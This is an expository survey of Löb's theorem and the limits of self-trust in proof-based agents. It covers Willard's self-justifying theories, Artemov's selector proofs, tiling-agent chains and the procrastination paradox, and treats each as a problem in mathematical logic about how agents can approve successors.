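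Weaver shows that no consistent T is reflectively coherent. His argument, taken from Feferman's 1962 paper, uses the formula "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". We reason in T about an arbitrary number g.

1. If g does not code a proof of 0 = 1, a finite calculation confirms this, and we can turn the calculation into a proof in T.
2. If g does code such a proof, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including that g does not code a proof of 0 = 1.
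3. So for every g, T proves that g does not code a proof of 0 = 1.

T can prove line 3. If T were reflectively coherent, it would also prove that no g codes a proof of 0 = 1, which is Con(T).

Grobner describes a program that produces the required proof for each g. In case 2 the proof is worthless, because it derives a false statement from a contradiction. This case never arises if T is consistent, but T cannot rule it out.

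Weaver's machine may therefore be unable to prove that a condition holds for every n, even if it knows that it can prove each instance. There may be no proof of the general statement for the machine to find, whereas the proof of A was only too long to write out, and the machine could have found it with enough time.

### Proofs of limited length

A real agent can only find proofs up to some length. Let Prov_k(φ) mean that φ has a proof in T of at most k characters. For any particular k and φ, T proves "if Prov_k(φ), then φ". Either φ has such a proof, in which case T proves φ, or T can prove, by going through every text of up to k characters, that none is a proof of φ.

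So the agent can justify trusting its own proofs up to a fixed length k, but the justification may be very long, because the number of texts to check grows exponentially with k. Shorter justifications exist for consistency. Grobner reports a result of Pavel Pudlák that PA and ZF can each prove that none of their own proofs of length up to m derives a contradiction, and that the length of these consistency proofs grows only polynomially in m.

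Critch's version of Löb's theorem limits how cheap such justifications can be. It concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, such as a claim about a program that searches for proofs of up to k characters. Suppose T proves, with a single proof for all k:

if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k).

Then there is some threshold such that T proves p(k) for every k above it.

The function f must grow fast enough because writing the number k takes about log k characters, and a proof about k is at least that long. Proofs also become longer when we turn them into proofs that a proof exists. Critch expects the new proof's length to be roughly proportional to the original's in a well-designed theorem prover. In that case, f only has to outgrow every multiple of log k, as the square root of k does.

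The proof follows Löb's, with bounds on proof length added. The self-referential sentence becomes "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows faster than log k but more slowly than f. Distribution adds the lengths of the two proofs and a constant, and inner necessitation multiplies the length by some factor. For large k, the resulting proof of p(k) fits within f(k) characters, so the supposition applies. This gives a single proof of the self-referential sentence for all large k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters, so the proof for that k fits within g(k) characters.

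Critch uses the theorem to analyse a program called FairBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this two-player game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. FairBot can read its opponent's code. It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects.

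FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself when their limit k is large enough. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all got this wrong at first, expecting each copy to search in vain for a proof that the other cooperates, and then defect. Let p(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. T can prove this for all k from FairBot's code. By the theorem, T proves p(k) for all large k, and the copies cooperate.

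The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) describes Löb's theorem as the basic case of this kind of self-reference, in which an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe.

FairBot benefits from the theorem because its code makes the conditional true, but proving that a plan is safe does not make it safe. Suppose designers gave T an axiom stating that, for every k, if an agent with limit k can prove within that limit that its plan is safe, then the plan is safe. For all large k, T would prove that the plan is safe, even if it is not. The proofs would need only about log k characters, so the agent could easily find them. Limiting the length of proofs therefore does not make a general axiom of self-trust harmless. The agent can still justify trust for one particular limit, if it has the resources to carry out the proof.

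### What the agent may still do

Löb's theorem does not prevent the agent from acting on a proof it has, because checking a particular proof requires no assumption about T as a whole.

The agent can also trust a weaker theory. Let F be any finite set of PA's axioms. Grobner's paper outlines the standard argument that PA, and any theory that extends it in the language of arithmetic, proves that F is consistent. The argument uses a formula that defines truth for sentences of limited complexity. The axioms in F are true and the rules of logic preserve truth, so F does not prove 0 = 1.

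By the same method, PA + "not φ" proves that F + "not φ" is consistent, and hence that F does not prove φ. PA therefore proves "if F proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. If Weaver's machine reasons in PA and limits its assistant to the first thousand axioms, it can act as soon as the assistant reports a proof of A.

The machine cannot trust all of PA in this way, even though every proof in PA uses only finitely many axioms. PA proves that, for every m, PA can prove the consistency of its first m axioms. But to conclude from this that the first m axioms are consistent for every m, the machine would need the inference that Weaver showed to be unavailable.

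Sergei Artemov argues that PA does prove its own consistency in a different sense. Given any proof in PA, a program can pick out the axioms that proof uses, prove in PA that they are consistent, and conclude that the proof does not end in 0 = 1. Grobner extends this method to ZF, but accepts that it provides no general way to pass from "provable" to "true". The method does not help an agent that has only been told that a proof exists, because the program needs the proof as its input.

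## Weaker forms of trust in one's own system

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence, the three derivability conditions, and the assumption that T proves "if Prov_T(φ), then φ". An agent that wants to keep some trust in itself must give up at least one of these. The proposals below differ in which one they give up, and so in what the agent may still conclude.

### Arithmetic without multiplication

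Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, calls a theory self-justifying if it proves its own consistency and is in fact consistent. The first condition is easy to meet. We can add an axiom to any list of axioms stating that no proof of 0 = 1 exists from the list together with this axiom itself. If the list includes PA, the result is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. Willard looked for axioms weak enough to remain consistent when this axiom is added.

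His theories have no symbols for addition and multiplication. Instead they use seven functions whose values never exceed their largest input, including subtraction, division and the logarithm. We can still express "x + y = z" by saying that subtracting x from z leaves y, but the theories do not prove that every two numbers have a product. Even so, for any consistent extension of PA, there is a self-justifying theory that proves all of the extension's Π1 theorems, translated into the language of subtraction and division.

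Löb's proof is blocked at the distribution condition because T cannot prove that products exist. The condition requires T to prove that proofs of "if φ, then χ" and of φ yield a proof of χ, which is shown by joining the two proofs. The code of the joined proof is roughly the product of their codes, because adding the lengths of two texts multiplies their codes. T therefore cannot prove in this way that the joined proof exists. Inner necessitation has a similar problem, since a proof that a proof exists is longer than the original.

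How much arithmetic a self-justifying theory must give up depends on what counts as a proof. Pavel Pudlák showed that no consistent extension of Robinson arithmetic, which has both addition and multiplication, proves its own consistency for ordinary proofs. Robert Solovay extended this to theories that prove only that every number has a successor, if they also prove PA's Π1 theorems about subtraction and division. So a self-justifying theory of Willard's kind that covers ordinary proofs cannot even prove that every number has a successor. It can keep addition if it claims consistency only for cut-free proofs, which may not use lemmas. Cut-free proofs can be enormously longer than ordinary ones, and an agent whose helper uses lemmas gets no assurance from this weaker claim.

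In return, each of Willard's theories T proves "if Prov_T(φ), then φ" for every Σ1 sentence φ in the new language. By Löb's theorem, PA cannot do this for all of its own Σ1 sentences. If the agent learns that T proves that a button gets pressed at some time, it can conclude that the button gets pressed.

Goals with "never" are now the difficult ones. Willard proves a version of Löb's theorem for theories that lack even the successor axiom. If such a theory T is consistent and proves PA's Π1 theorems, then there is at least one Π1 sentence φ for which T does not prove "if Prov_T(φ), then φ". In PA, assuming consistency was enough to infer φ from Prov(φ) for these sentences, because PA can prove that a counterexample to a Π1 theorem would lead to a contradiction. Willard's theories cannot repeat this argument, because the proof that a particular number is a counterexample has a larger code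 than the number itself, and they cannot prove that a number that large exists.

They prove a substitute, which Willard calls the tangibility reflection principle. Suppose T proves that the world is never destroyed. The agent may conclude that nothing destroys the world up to time x, provided that x is "tangible", which in one version means that some number is larger than x + 1. Every ordinary number is tangible, and T can prove this for each particular number but not for all numbers at once. The agent can therefore trust the theorem up to any time it can name.

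Willard was partly interested in how people find the "psychological desire to think" when no conventional theory can assume its own consistency. He answers that a thinker can assume that whatever it proves holds for numbers of reasonable size. He admits that his theories are awkward. For an agent with Π2 goals the problem is more serious, because the theories that cover ordinary proofs do not prove the Π2 sentence "For every time there is a later time." An agent using one of these theories can hardly plan for an endless series of requests.

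The agent's proof of its own consistency is also no evidence that it is consistent, because its designers built that claim into the axioms. The evidence is Willard's proof, carried out in ordinary mathematics outside the agent's system, that adding the claim does not make the system inconsistent. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) presents a later theory of this kind, about sets instead of numbers.

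### Knowing that one is truthful, or which program one is

Löb's self-referential sentence requires an arithmetical formula for provability, because we have to put the code of a sentence into it. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, instead studies theories that express their own provability with a symbol □, which is added to the language of arithmetic and goes in front of a sentence as "not" does. For such a theory T, □φ means that T proves φ. T is true if all its axioms hold for the ordinary natural numbers when we read □ this way.

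Such a theory can contain either of two claims about itself.

- **Truthfulness.** For every n, if □φ(n), then φ(n). There is one axiom for each formula φ.
- **Exact index.** A particular program, which the axioms specify, lists exactly the theorems of T.

If T contains both, along with some mild further axioms, T is not true. Alexander traces versions of this result to Paul Benacerraf, Hilary Putnam, Roger Penrose and others. One proof uses programs that list numbers.

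1. Let φ(x) be "program x never lists the number x".
2. From its exact index, T can construct a program e that searches through the proofs in T and lists x whenever it finds a proof of φ(x).
3. We reason in T. Suppose e lists the number e. Then □φ(e), so by truthfulness φ(e) holds, which means that e never lists e. This is a contradiction, so e never lists e.
4. T has now proved φ(e). The search will find this proof, and e will list e. So T has proved something false.

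Without the exact index, T can still contain the claim that some program lists its theorems. T then proves that there is a program e like the one in line 2, that e never lists itself, and that T does not prove this about e. This causes no contradiction because T does not identify e. William Reinhardt conjectured that a true theory could contain the claims that it is truthful and that it has some index, and Timothy Carlson proved it. In Alexander's words, such a machine can know "I am a machine" without knowing which one. Alexander proved that a true theory can instead contain its exact index if it does not have to contain the claim that it is truthful.

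Carlson's result seems to supply the unsupported line in the parent agent's argument. Truthfulness covers every n at once, so it implies that for every action b, if □Safe(b), then Safe(b). But the parent also has to establish that its successor acts only on proofs in T. When it reads the successor's code, it finds a program that searches for proofs from a certain list of axioms. To apply truthfulness, it would have to recognise this list as its own, which amounts to knowing its exact index. The parent might therefore be unable to trust even a perfect copy of itself. Weaver's machine has the same problem, because its designers wanted it to know for certain that its assistant reasons in T.

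Alexander also studies families of theories that refer to one another. Suppose we order the theories so that there is no infinite descending sequence. Then there is a true family in which each theory contains the exact index of every theory, including itself, and the truthfulness of all the theories below it. In another true family, each theory also contains its own truthfulness, but it contains exact indices only for the theories below it and, for the rest, only the claim that each has some index.

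The proof for the first family uses the fact that a program can obtain its own code, which lets us write axioms that mention the program listing them. We then prove the theories true from the bottom up, since each truthfulness axiom concerns a lower theory whose truth we have already established. If the order has an endless descent, there is no bottom to start from. Alexander shows that in that case both results fail for theories that can also express basic facts about computable ordinals. Without those facts, some orders with an endless descent work, but the proof is indirect and does not produce an example.

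### Consistency one derivation at a time

In *Provability of Consistency*, Sergei Artemov (2026) keeps PA and the derivability conditions but changes what counts as a proof of consistency. The standard sentence Con(PA) states that, for every x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov objects that this is too strong, because in a nonstandard model "every x" includes extra numbers that code no real derivation. He proposes expressing consistency as an infinite series of statements instead: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on.

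PA proves each statement in the series. For a proof of the whole series, Artemov requires a selector, a program that turns each n into a proof of the nth statement, and a verifier, a single proof in PA that the selector always succeeds. Given a derivation, his selector finds a limit on the complexity of its formulas. It then proves that 0 = 1 is not a line of the derivation by using PA's definition of truth for formulas up to that limit, as in the proof that any finite set of PA's axioms is consistent.

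A simpler example uses the theory T_ω. Let T_0 be PA, let each T_{n+1} be T_n plus the axiom Con(T_n), and let T_ω be the union of these theories. By Gödel's second theorem, T_ω does not prove Con(T_ω). But any one derivation in T_ω uses only the axioms of some T_n, and Con(T_n) is an axiom of T_ω. Given a derivation, a selector therefore only has to find such an n and output the axiom Con(T_n).

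The objection about nonstandard numbers proves too much. In the standard model, "every number" means every ordinary number, so Con(PA) means exactly that PA is consistent. If the existence of other models changed the meaning of Con(PA), it would also change the meaning of "the world is never destroyed" and of the verifier, which also begins with "for every x".

A more serious worry is that proofs of this kind are too easy to obtain. Grobner shows that every theory containing elementary arithmetic, consistent or not, has a selector proof of its own consistency. His selector is the program described earlier, which outputs a worthless proof if the number does code a proof of 0 = 1. Two early reactions on FOM, a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, were also sceptical. *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* calls the notion very weak and compares it to Rosser consistency. A Rosser proof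 of a sentence is a proof with no earlier refutation of that sentence. Since 0 = 1 has a refutation with a definite code, there are only finitely many candidates for a Rosser proof of it, and PA can check them all. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, thought this kind of thing had long been known. He recalled that Michael Detlefsen had once argued for the same conclusion using Rosser's predicates, without convincing him.

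Artemov accepts that some selectors are "gerrymandered" and requires, in addition to the formal proof, an informal proof of consistency that is convincing in its own right. The formal proof then shows that the informal one uses nothing beyond PA. He points out that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also depends on informal judgement, because someone has to decide that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's sentence does not.

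That reply is fair for a mathematician, who can weigh the informal proof, but it is less helpful for an agent that has only the formal part. For example, PA + "PA is inconsistent" proves that its own false axiom is true, so even Artemov's preferred selector works there. The informal argument fails because one of the axioms is false, but an agent reasoning in the theory has no way to notice this.

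Even in PA, the selector does not let the agent act just because it learns that a proof exists. An earlier paper by Artemov, *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), explains why the selector has to be explicit. If PA proves only that every statement in a series has some proof, we have to assume that PA is 1-consistent to conclude that PA proves each statement. With a selector we don't need this assumption, because the selector outputs a particular number p for each statement φ, and for each particular p, PA proves "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ".

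The method therefore works only when the agent has a specific proof to refer to. An agent that knows only Prov_PA(A) has no specific p, so it would need the general statement "for every p, if p codes a proof of A, then A". PA proves every instance of this statement, and even has a selector proof for the whole series, but the general statement is the local reflection axiom for A. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it only if PA proves A.

 

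Gadsby proved in *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) that if a selector's proofs of the instances of a general statement all use axioms from one finite set, and PA can verify this, then PA also proves the general statement. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem therefore rules out such a selector for the consistency of PA. A selector for PA's consistency must use more and more of PA's induction axioms as the derivations it covers become more complex.

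Artemov reports an observation by Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire that PA has no selector proof of consistency for any theory that contains PA + Con(PA), although it does have one for some smaller extensions of PA. A parent that reasons in PA therefore could not use a selector proof to approve a successor whose theory includes Con(PA).

Artemov concludes that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI. He is right that PA can certify each derivation a system has produced. But an agent that has a derivation could already check it line by line, so this certification does not justify any additional actions.

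### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Philosophers and computer scientists often describe idealised reasoners with epistemic logics, which have an operator K for "the agent knows that" and sometimes an operator B for "the agent believes that". Most logics of knowledge include the axiom "if Kφ, then φ" for every φ, because nobody can know something false. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that a theory cannot prove this same principle about its own provability.

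If we replace Prov_T with K in the proof of Löb's theorem, distribution and necessitation become standard rules of logics of knowledge and belief. Inner necessitation becomes positive introspection, which says that an agent that knows φ knows that it knows φ. If the agent can also consider self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows, and together with the truth axiom it implies that the agent knows everything. Ahrenbach finds this problem in S5, the most common logic of knowledge, and in Jaakko Hintikka's S4. KD45, the usual logic of belief, requires beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily true, and consistency is enough to produce a contradiction with Löb's theorem.

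Ahrenbach's two replacement logics give up positive introspection. Knowledge still implies truth and belief, and beliefs are still consistent. In the first logic, an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ. The second requires only that such an agent does not know that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach rejects a stronger condition, that an agent that believes φ also believes that it knows φ, because this would bring back positive introspection for belief.

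Giving up positive introspection does not block a shorter argument, the knower paradox. The paradox still applies to this agent, which is meant to keep full trust in its own knowledge and lose only some insight into what it knows. Let δ be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know δ".

1. If the agent knows δ, then δ is true.
2. If δ is true, the agent does not know δ.
3. So the agent does not know δ.
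4. That is what δ states, so δ is true.
5. We have now proved δ, so by necessitation the agent knows δ. This contradicts line 3.

The new logics keep both the truth axiom and necessitation, which the argument uses, so they are consistent only as long as they contain no sentence like δ. Ahrenbach does not accept the absence of such sentences as a defence of the older logics, arguing that humans and advanced artificial agents can reason about them. To be safe in the intended sense, the new logics would have to weaken the truth axiom or necessitation as well. The argument does not apply to the belief operator by itself, since an agent's beliefs need not be true.

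An agent that acts on proofs in PA cannot give up positive introspection, because for such an agent knowing φ means having a proof of φ, and PA proves inner necessitation.

### Trust held outside the system

Morgan Rogers argues in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* that the agent never needed to prove its own soundness. Even an agent that works alone assumes, whenever it acts on a proof, that the theorem is true of the world. No proof in T can establish this, because it depends on what T's symbols refer to. For example, a chess program whose rules omit castling can reason flawlessly from those rules and still be wrong about the game.

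An agent that acts on proofs must already believe that T is sound. Rogers places this belief outside T rather than among its axioms, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it. The agent starts out less than certain of the belief, tests it against experience, and revises its reasoning when a prediction fails. According to Rogers, the same belief covers proofs from any source, so the agent can rely on a helper's proof of A in T as it would on its own.

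Demski, who also co-wrote *Understanding Trust*, asked in reply what this agent would do differently. If its reasoning stays the same, it is the agent that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described, and it still cannot approve its successor. If the belief affects its reasoning, the agent in effect uses a stronger system, T together with the claim that T is sound. It can then trust agents that use T, but not agents that share its outside belief, so it cannot trust itself. Rogers answered that the parent need not care what the successor believes, as long as the successor's proofs are proofs in T. Demski thought one might as well solve the problem by "forgetting Lob's theorem".

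The two cases from the start of the report differ here. Outside trust is enough for Weaver's machine when its assistant reports a proof of A, because the machine has learned one definite fact, Prov_T(A), and a rule lets it infer A from that fact.

The parent has to show, for every action b, that if the successor finds a proof of Safe(b), then Safe(b) is true. A rule for handling finished reports does not apply here, because the parent has no report yet and is only supposing that the successor finds a proof. To use its trust in T here, the parent has to add it as a premise, which means reasoning in T + RFN(T). It can then prove that a successor that acts only on proofs in T is safe to build. But a successor that reasons as the parent now does would act on proofs in T + RFN(T), and the parent cannot approve that successor.

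Rogers objected that any definition of trust under which an agent fails to trust itself must be bad, and Demski later conceded that he had insisted on his definition too stubbornly. The delegation problem remains under either definition. A parent that reasons only in T cannot prove that building its equal is safe. If it also uses its extra belief, it has to build a successor that reasons without that belief.

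## Chains of successors with full trust

A parent that adds trust in T to its axioms has to build a successor without that trust. To allow a longer line of successors, designers can give the first agent several layers of reflection, and each generation gives up one. Here, an agent *fully trusts* its successor if the agent's theory proves uniform reflection for the successor's theory, for all formulas.

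### A supply of trust that runs out

As before, let R_0 be PA and let R_(k+1) be R_k + RFN(R_k). Suppose the first agent reasons in R_3. It can approve a successor that reasons in R_2, which can approve one that reasons in R_1, which can approve one that reasons in PA. This fourth agent cannot approve a successor that uses all of PA.

Fallenstein and Soares describe the same arrangement with ZFC at the bottom and seven layers on top, so their agent can rewrite itself seven times. To show that all the layers are consistent, they assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, an infinite size so large that the sets below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. They don't find this solution particularly satisfactory. Adding more layers hardly helps, because an agent that rewrote itself every second would use up a million layers in less than twelve days.

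Infinite ordinals give the agent more freedom, but its line of successors must still end. An agent that reasons in R_ω, the union of R_0, R_1, R_2 and so on, can approve a successor that reasons in R_k for any finite k. It has to choose k when it builds that successor, and from then on the layers run out as before. An agent that reasons in R_(ω+1) can leave the choice to its successor, which reasons in R_ω. Higher ordinals allow more postponements of this kind. But an agent with α layers can approve only successors with fewer than α layers, so the ordinals decrease at every step. As with Goodstein sequences, this descent must end, so every such line has a last agent.

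### A chain with no last agent

For an endless line, we can number the theories in the other direction and let each one state the soundness of the next:

T_n = PA + RFN(T_(n+1)), for every n.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call such a chain a waterfall. The definition of T_0 mentions T_1, the definition of T_1 mentions T_2, and so on without end, so it is not obvious that the equation defines anything. Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that equations of this kind have exactly one solution, if theories with the same theorems count as the same.

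Unfortunately, the equation holds if every T_n proves everything. In that case T_(n+1) proves 0 = 1, and the axiom "if T_(n+1) proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" lets T_n prove it too. Since the equation has only one solution, all the theories are inconsistent.

We can also show this directly from Löb's theorem. Let χ be the sentence "every T_n is inconsistent".

1. We reason in PA and suppose that PA proves χ.
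2. Every T_n contains PA, so every T_n proves χ, and in particular that T_(n+1) is inconsistent.
3. But T_n also proves that T_(n+1) is consistent, by its reflection axiom for 0 = 1. So every T_n is inconsistent, which is χ.
4. PA therefore proves "if Prov_PA(χ), then χ". By Löb's theorem PA proves χ, and since PA is sound, χ is true.

Line 3 uses only the consistency of the next theory, so the chain would still fail if each theory trusted the next only to be consistent. The argument depends on PA verifying, in one proof that covers every n, that T_n proves T_(n+1) consistent. No computer can list a sequence of consistent extensions of PA for which such a proof exists in PA, a general result that Łełyk and Walsh credit to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay.

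### Trust with a condition attached

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoid the contradiction by attaching a condition to each reflection axiom. The condition concerns ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The axioms of T_n, besides those of PA, are now:

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then for every x, if T_(n+1) proves φ(x), then φ(x).

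There is again one axiom for each formula φ. If ZF is consistent, the condition holds for every actual number n, and PA can confirm it for any particular n by checking what n codes. So T_0 proves uniform reflection for T_1, T_1 proves it for T_2, and so on, which means each agent in the chain fully trusts the next. But PA cannot prove that the condition holds for all n, because that would prove ZF consistent. PA therefore cannot prove that every T_n trusts its successor, and the argument from Löb's theorem fails.

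It helps to change the condition slightly, to "no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF", which is the version Łełyk and Walsh use. If ZF were inconsistent, every theory from the first number coding such a proof onward would be plain PA.

The proof that these theories are consistent, which *Waterfall Truth Predicates* credits to Jacob Hilton, starts by supposing the worst about ZF.

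1. We reason in ZF and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction.
2. PA can check what n codes, so it refutes the condition for n. The extra axioms of T_n are then trivially true, and T_n proves only what PA proves.
3. For smaller numbers the condition holds. So T_(n−1) amounts to PA with one layer of reflection, T_(n−2) to PA with two, and T_0 to PA with n layers, which is R_n.
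4. ZF can define truth for arithmetical sentences and prove that R_n is sound. So T_0 is consistent.
5. ZF has now proved that if ZF is inconsistent, T_0 is consistent. It follows in ZF that if T_0 is inconsistent, ZF is consistent.
6. We step outside ZF and suppose that T_0 really is inconsistent. This is a true Σ1 sentence, so ZF proves it. By line 5, ZF then proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem ZF is inconsistent.

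So if ZF is consistent, T_0 is consistent. T_0 proves that T_1 is consistent, and the Π1 theorems of a consistent theory are true, so T_1 is consistent. The same argument shows that T_2 and every later theory in the chain are consistent.

Albert Visser had found a chain like this 25 years earlier. His *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* (1988) contrasts the ascending hierarchies that Turing and Feferman studied with descending ones, which "rest on presumption". The agent that reasons in T_0 starts out trusting T_1, whose axioms express trust in T_2, and so on, so trust in each theory depends on trust in the next. Łełyk and Walsh reproduce Visser's theorem over a weaker base theory than PA and point out that the theories are not 1-consistent.

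### What the agents believe about their successors

The theories of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff are not 1-consistent either, because each of them proves the false Σ1 sentence "ZF is inconsistent".

To see this, let U_n be T_n + "ZF is consistent". The added axiom implies every condition in the chain, so U_n proves uniform reflection for T_(n+1), and PA can verify this for all n in a single proof. By this reflection, U_n proves that T_(n+1) does not prove "ZF is inconsistent", since otherwise ZF would be inconsistent. So T_(n+1) stays consistent when we add "ZF is consistent" to it, which means U_n proves that U_(n+1) is consistent. PA can verify this for every n too, so by the earlier argument from Löb's theorem, every U_n is inconsistent. Each T_n therefore proves "ZF is inconsistent".

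An agent that reasons in T_0 therefore believes that some number codes a contradiction in ZF. Let n be the smallest such number. The agent can use lines 2 and 3 of Hilton's proof to conclude that its own theory is PA with n layers of reflection, that each successor will have one layer fewer, and that the nth successor will reason in plain PA. So it believes that it belongs to one of the finite lines described at the start of this section.

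The agent cannot say how long the line of successors is. For any particular number, such as 10 or a million, it can check that the number does not code a contradiction in ZF, so it knows that the line is longer than that. Each successor does the same. The number n that they all believe exists is found only in nonstandard models.

As in the earlier PA example, an agent that wants a button pressed may therefore leave the job to a computer that will press it if it finds a contradiction in ZF, and the button is never pressed.

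Apart from such errors, the agents' theories are strong. For every k, T_0 proves everything R_k proves, so it proves Goodstein's theorem. Each theory in the chain also proves everything the next one proves. If T_(n+1) proves φ, then T_n proves Prov_T_(n+1)(φ), and φ follows by reflection. The theories get strictly weaker along the chain, since T_n proves that T_(n+1) is consistent and T_(n+1) does not prove this.

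For that reason, no agent in the chain can trust an exact copy of itself. An agent that reasons in T_0 cannot approve still reasoning in T_0 tomorrow, so it has to switch to T_1 first. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop, counts this as a defect because an agent should not want to rewrite itself whenever it examines its own code.

### The procrastination theorem

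Every endless chain with full trust has false theorems, whatever its axioms look like, so replacing the condition about ZF with another one can't repair the chain. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the reason with an agent that wants a certain button pressed and doesn't mind when. At each step the agent can press the button or leave everything unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed even later. Either way the button gets pressed, so there is no harm in waiting. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

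In the story, the agent trusts a copy of itself, which Löb's theorem already rules out for consistent theories. Along an endless chain of theories, the same reasoning produces no contradiction, but Yudkowsky used it in *The Procrastination Paradox* to show that the theories cannot all be sound. The note is one of the December 2013 workshop reports listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

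Let T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on be theories that contain PA, and suppose that a single program lists the axioms of all of them and that each T_i proves uniform reflection for T_(i+1). There is one agent for each theory. Agent i has one chance to press the button, at step i, and follows this rule:

press the button, unless T_i proves that a later agent will press it.

Let L(i) be the sentence "some agent after agent i presses the button". Agent i's rule mentions L(i), which depends on the later agents' rules, but we can express the rules and the sentences L(i) in arithmetic by the method that produced Löb's self-referential sentence.

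**Theorem.** Every T_i proves L(i), and no agent ever presses the button.

For the proof, we reason in T_i.

1. Agent i + 1 either presses the button or does not.
2. If it presses the button, an agent after agent i has pressed it, so L(i) is true.
3. If it does not, then by its rule T_(i+1) proves L(i+1).
4. By reflection for T_(i+1), L(i+1) is then true. So some agent after agent i + 1 presses the button. That agent also comes after agent i, so L(i) is true.
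5. L(i) is true in both cases.

This is a proof of L(i) in T_i, so agent i follows its rule and does not press the button. The argument works for every i, so nobody presses the button. L(i) is therefore false for every i, and every theory in the chain has a false theorem.

The false sentence L(i) is Σ2. Agent j presses the button when no number codes a proof of L(j) in T_j, which is a Π1 condition. L(i) states that some agent j greater than i presses the button, so it has the form "some j such that every p". The proof uses trust only in line 4, where it applies reflection only to L(i+1). The theorem therefore applies to an agent even if it trusts its successor only about Σ2 sentences.

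Łełyk and Walsh quote a theorem of Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh that no computer can list a sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. Since 2-consistency is the same as Σ2-soundness, the procrastination argument gives another proof. It also shows more than the theorem, which implies only that at least one theory in a computer-listed sequence of this kind is not 2-consistent, because it shows that none of them is.

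### Why nothing looks wrong

The chain of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff is consistent if ZF is, but its agents still procrastinate. They also never see anything that contradicts their beliefs. When agent 1,000,000 takes its turn, nobody has pressed the button, which is consistent with the agent's theory because the theory proves only that somebody will press it later.

Agent 5 does not press the button because T_5 proves L(5). The existence of that proof is a true Σ1 fact, so T_0 proves it, and therefore proves that agent 5 does not press the button. The same holds for each later agent. But T_0 also proves that one of them does press it, so T_0 is ω-inconsistent. If T_0 could prove the single statement that T_n proves L(n) for every agent n in the line, it would prove that nobody presses the button, contradicting its proof that someone does. In the unconditional chain T_0 can prove this statement,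 which is another way to see that that chain is inconsistent. With the condition about ZF, T_0 can verify the proofs only one at a time.

The rule works much better in a finite line. Suppose four agents reason in R_3, R_2, R_1 and PA, in that order, and each follows the same rule. No agent comes after the last one, so PA refutes the claim that a later agent will press the button. Since PA is consistent, it does not also prove the claim, and the last agent presses the button. R_1 proves that PA is consistent, so the agent reasoning in R_1 can prove that the last agent will press the button, as can the two agents before it. These three agents therefore correctly wait.

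The agents in the endless chain rely on the same reasoning. They believe that the chain eventually reaches an agent that reasons in plain PA and has no trust left to justify waiting, so they expect that agent to press the button. This expectation is false, and it comes from their false belief about ZF.

Real agents cannot follow the rule exactly, since no finite search can establish that a proof does not exist. Suppose each agent instead presses the button if it has found no proof within some time limit. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain, the agents still find their proofs in time, and nobody presses the button, if the limit grows fast enough with i. The proofs of L(i) all follow the five lines above, and the only part that grows much is the check that no number up to i codes a contradiction in ZF. With this time limit, the false theorem is only Σ1, because a computation can check whether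 agent j has pressed the button.

An agent that cannot trust its successor avoids the procrastination paradox. If both reason in ZFC, the agent has no proof that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call an agent's inability to approve successors like itself the Löbian obstacle. They conclude that this obstacle is how ZFC solves the paradox, and that a good way around it must not bring the paradox back. They also argue that the paradox does not depend on formal proofs, because it requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning. Almost the same difficulty has arisen in a system that replaces proofs with probabilities.

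### The same pattern with truth

The rule becomes contradictory if we replace "T_i proves that a later agent will press it" with "a later agent will press it". Each agent in the infinite line would then have to press the button exactly if no later agent does. If agent i pressed the button, no later agent could press it. But then nobody after agent i + 1 would press it, so the rule would require agent i + 1 to press it, which is a contradiction. So no agent can press the button, but in that case the rule requires every agent to press it.

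This is Yablo's paradox. Stephen Yablo published it in 1985, using an infinite list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue. Visser had reached it independently, using a descending hierarchy of truth predicates. According to Visser's *Enayat Theories* (2019), this argument appeared as a preprint in 1985 and becomes Yablo's if the indices on the predicates are dropped.

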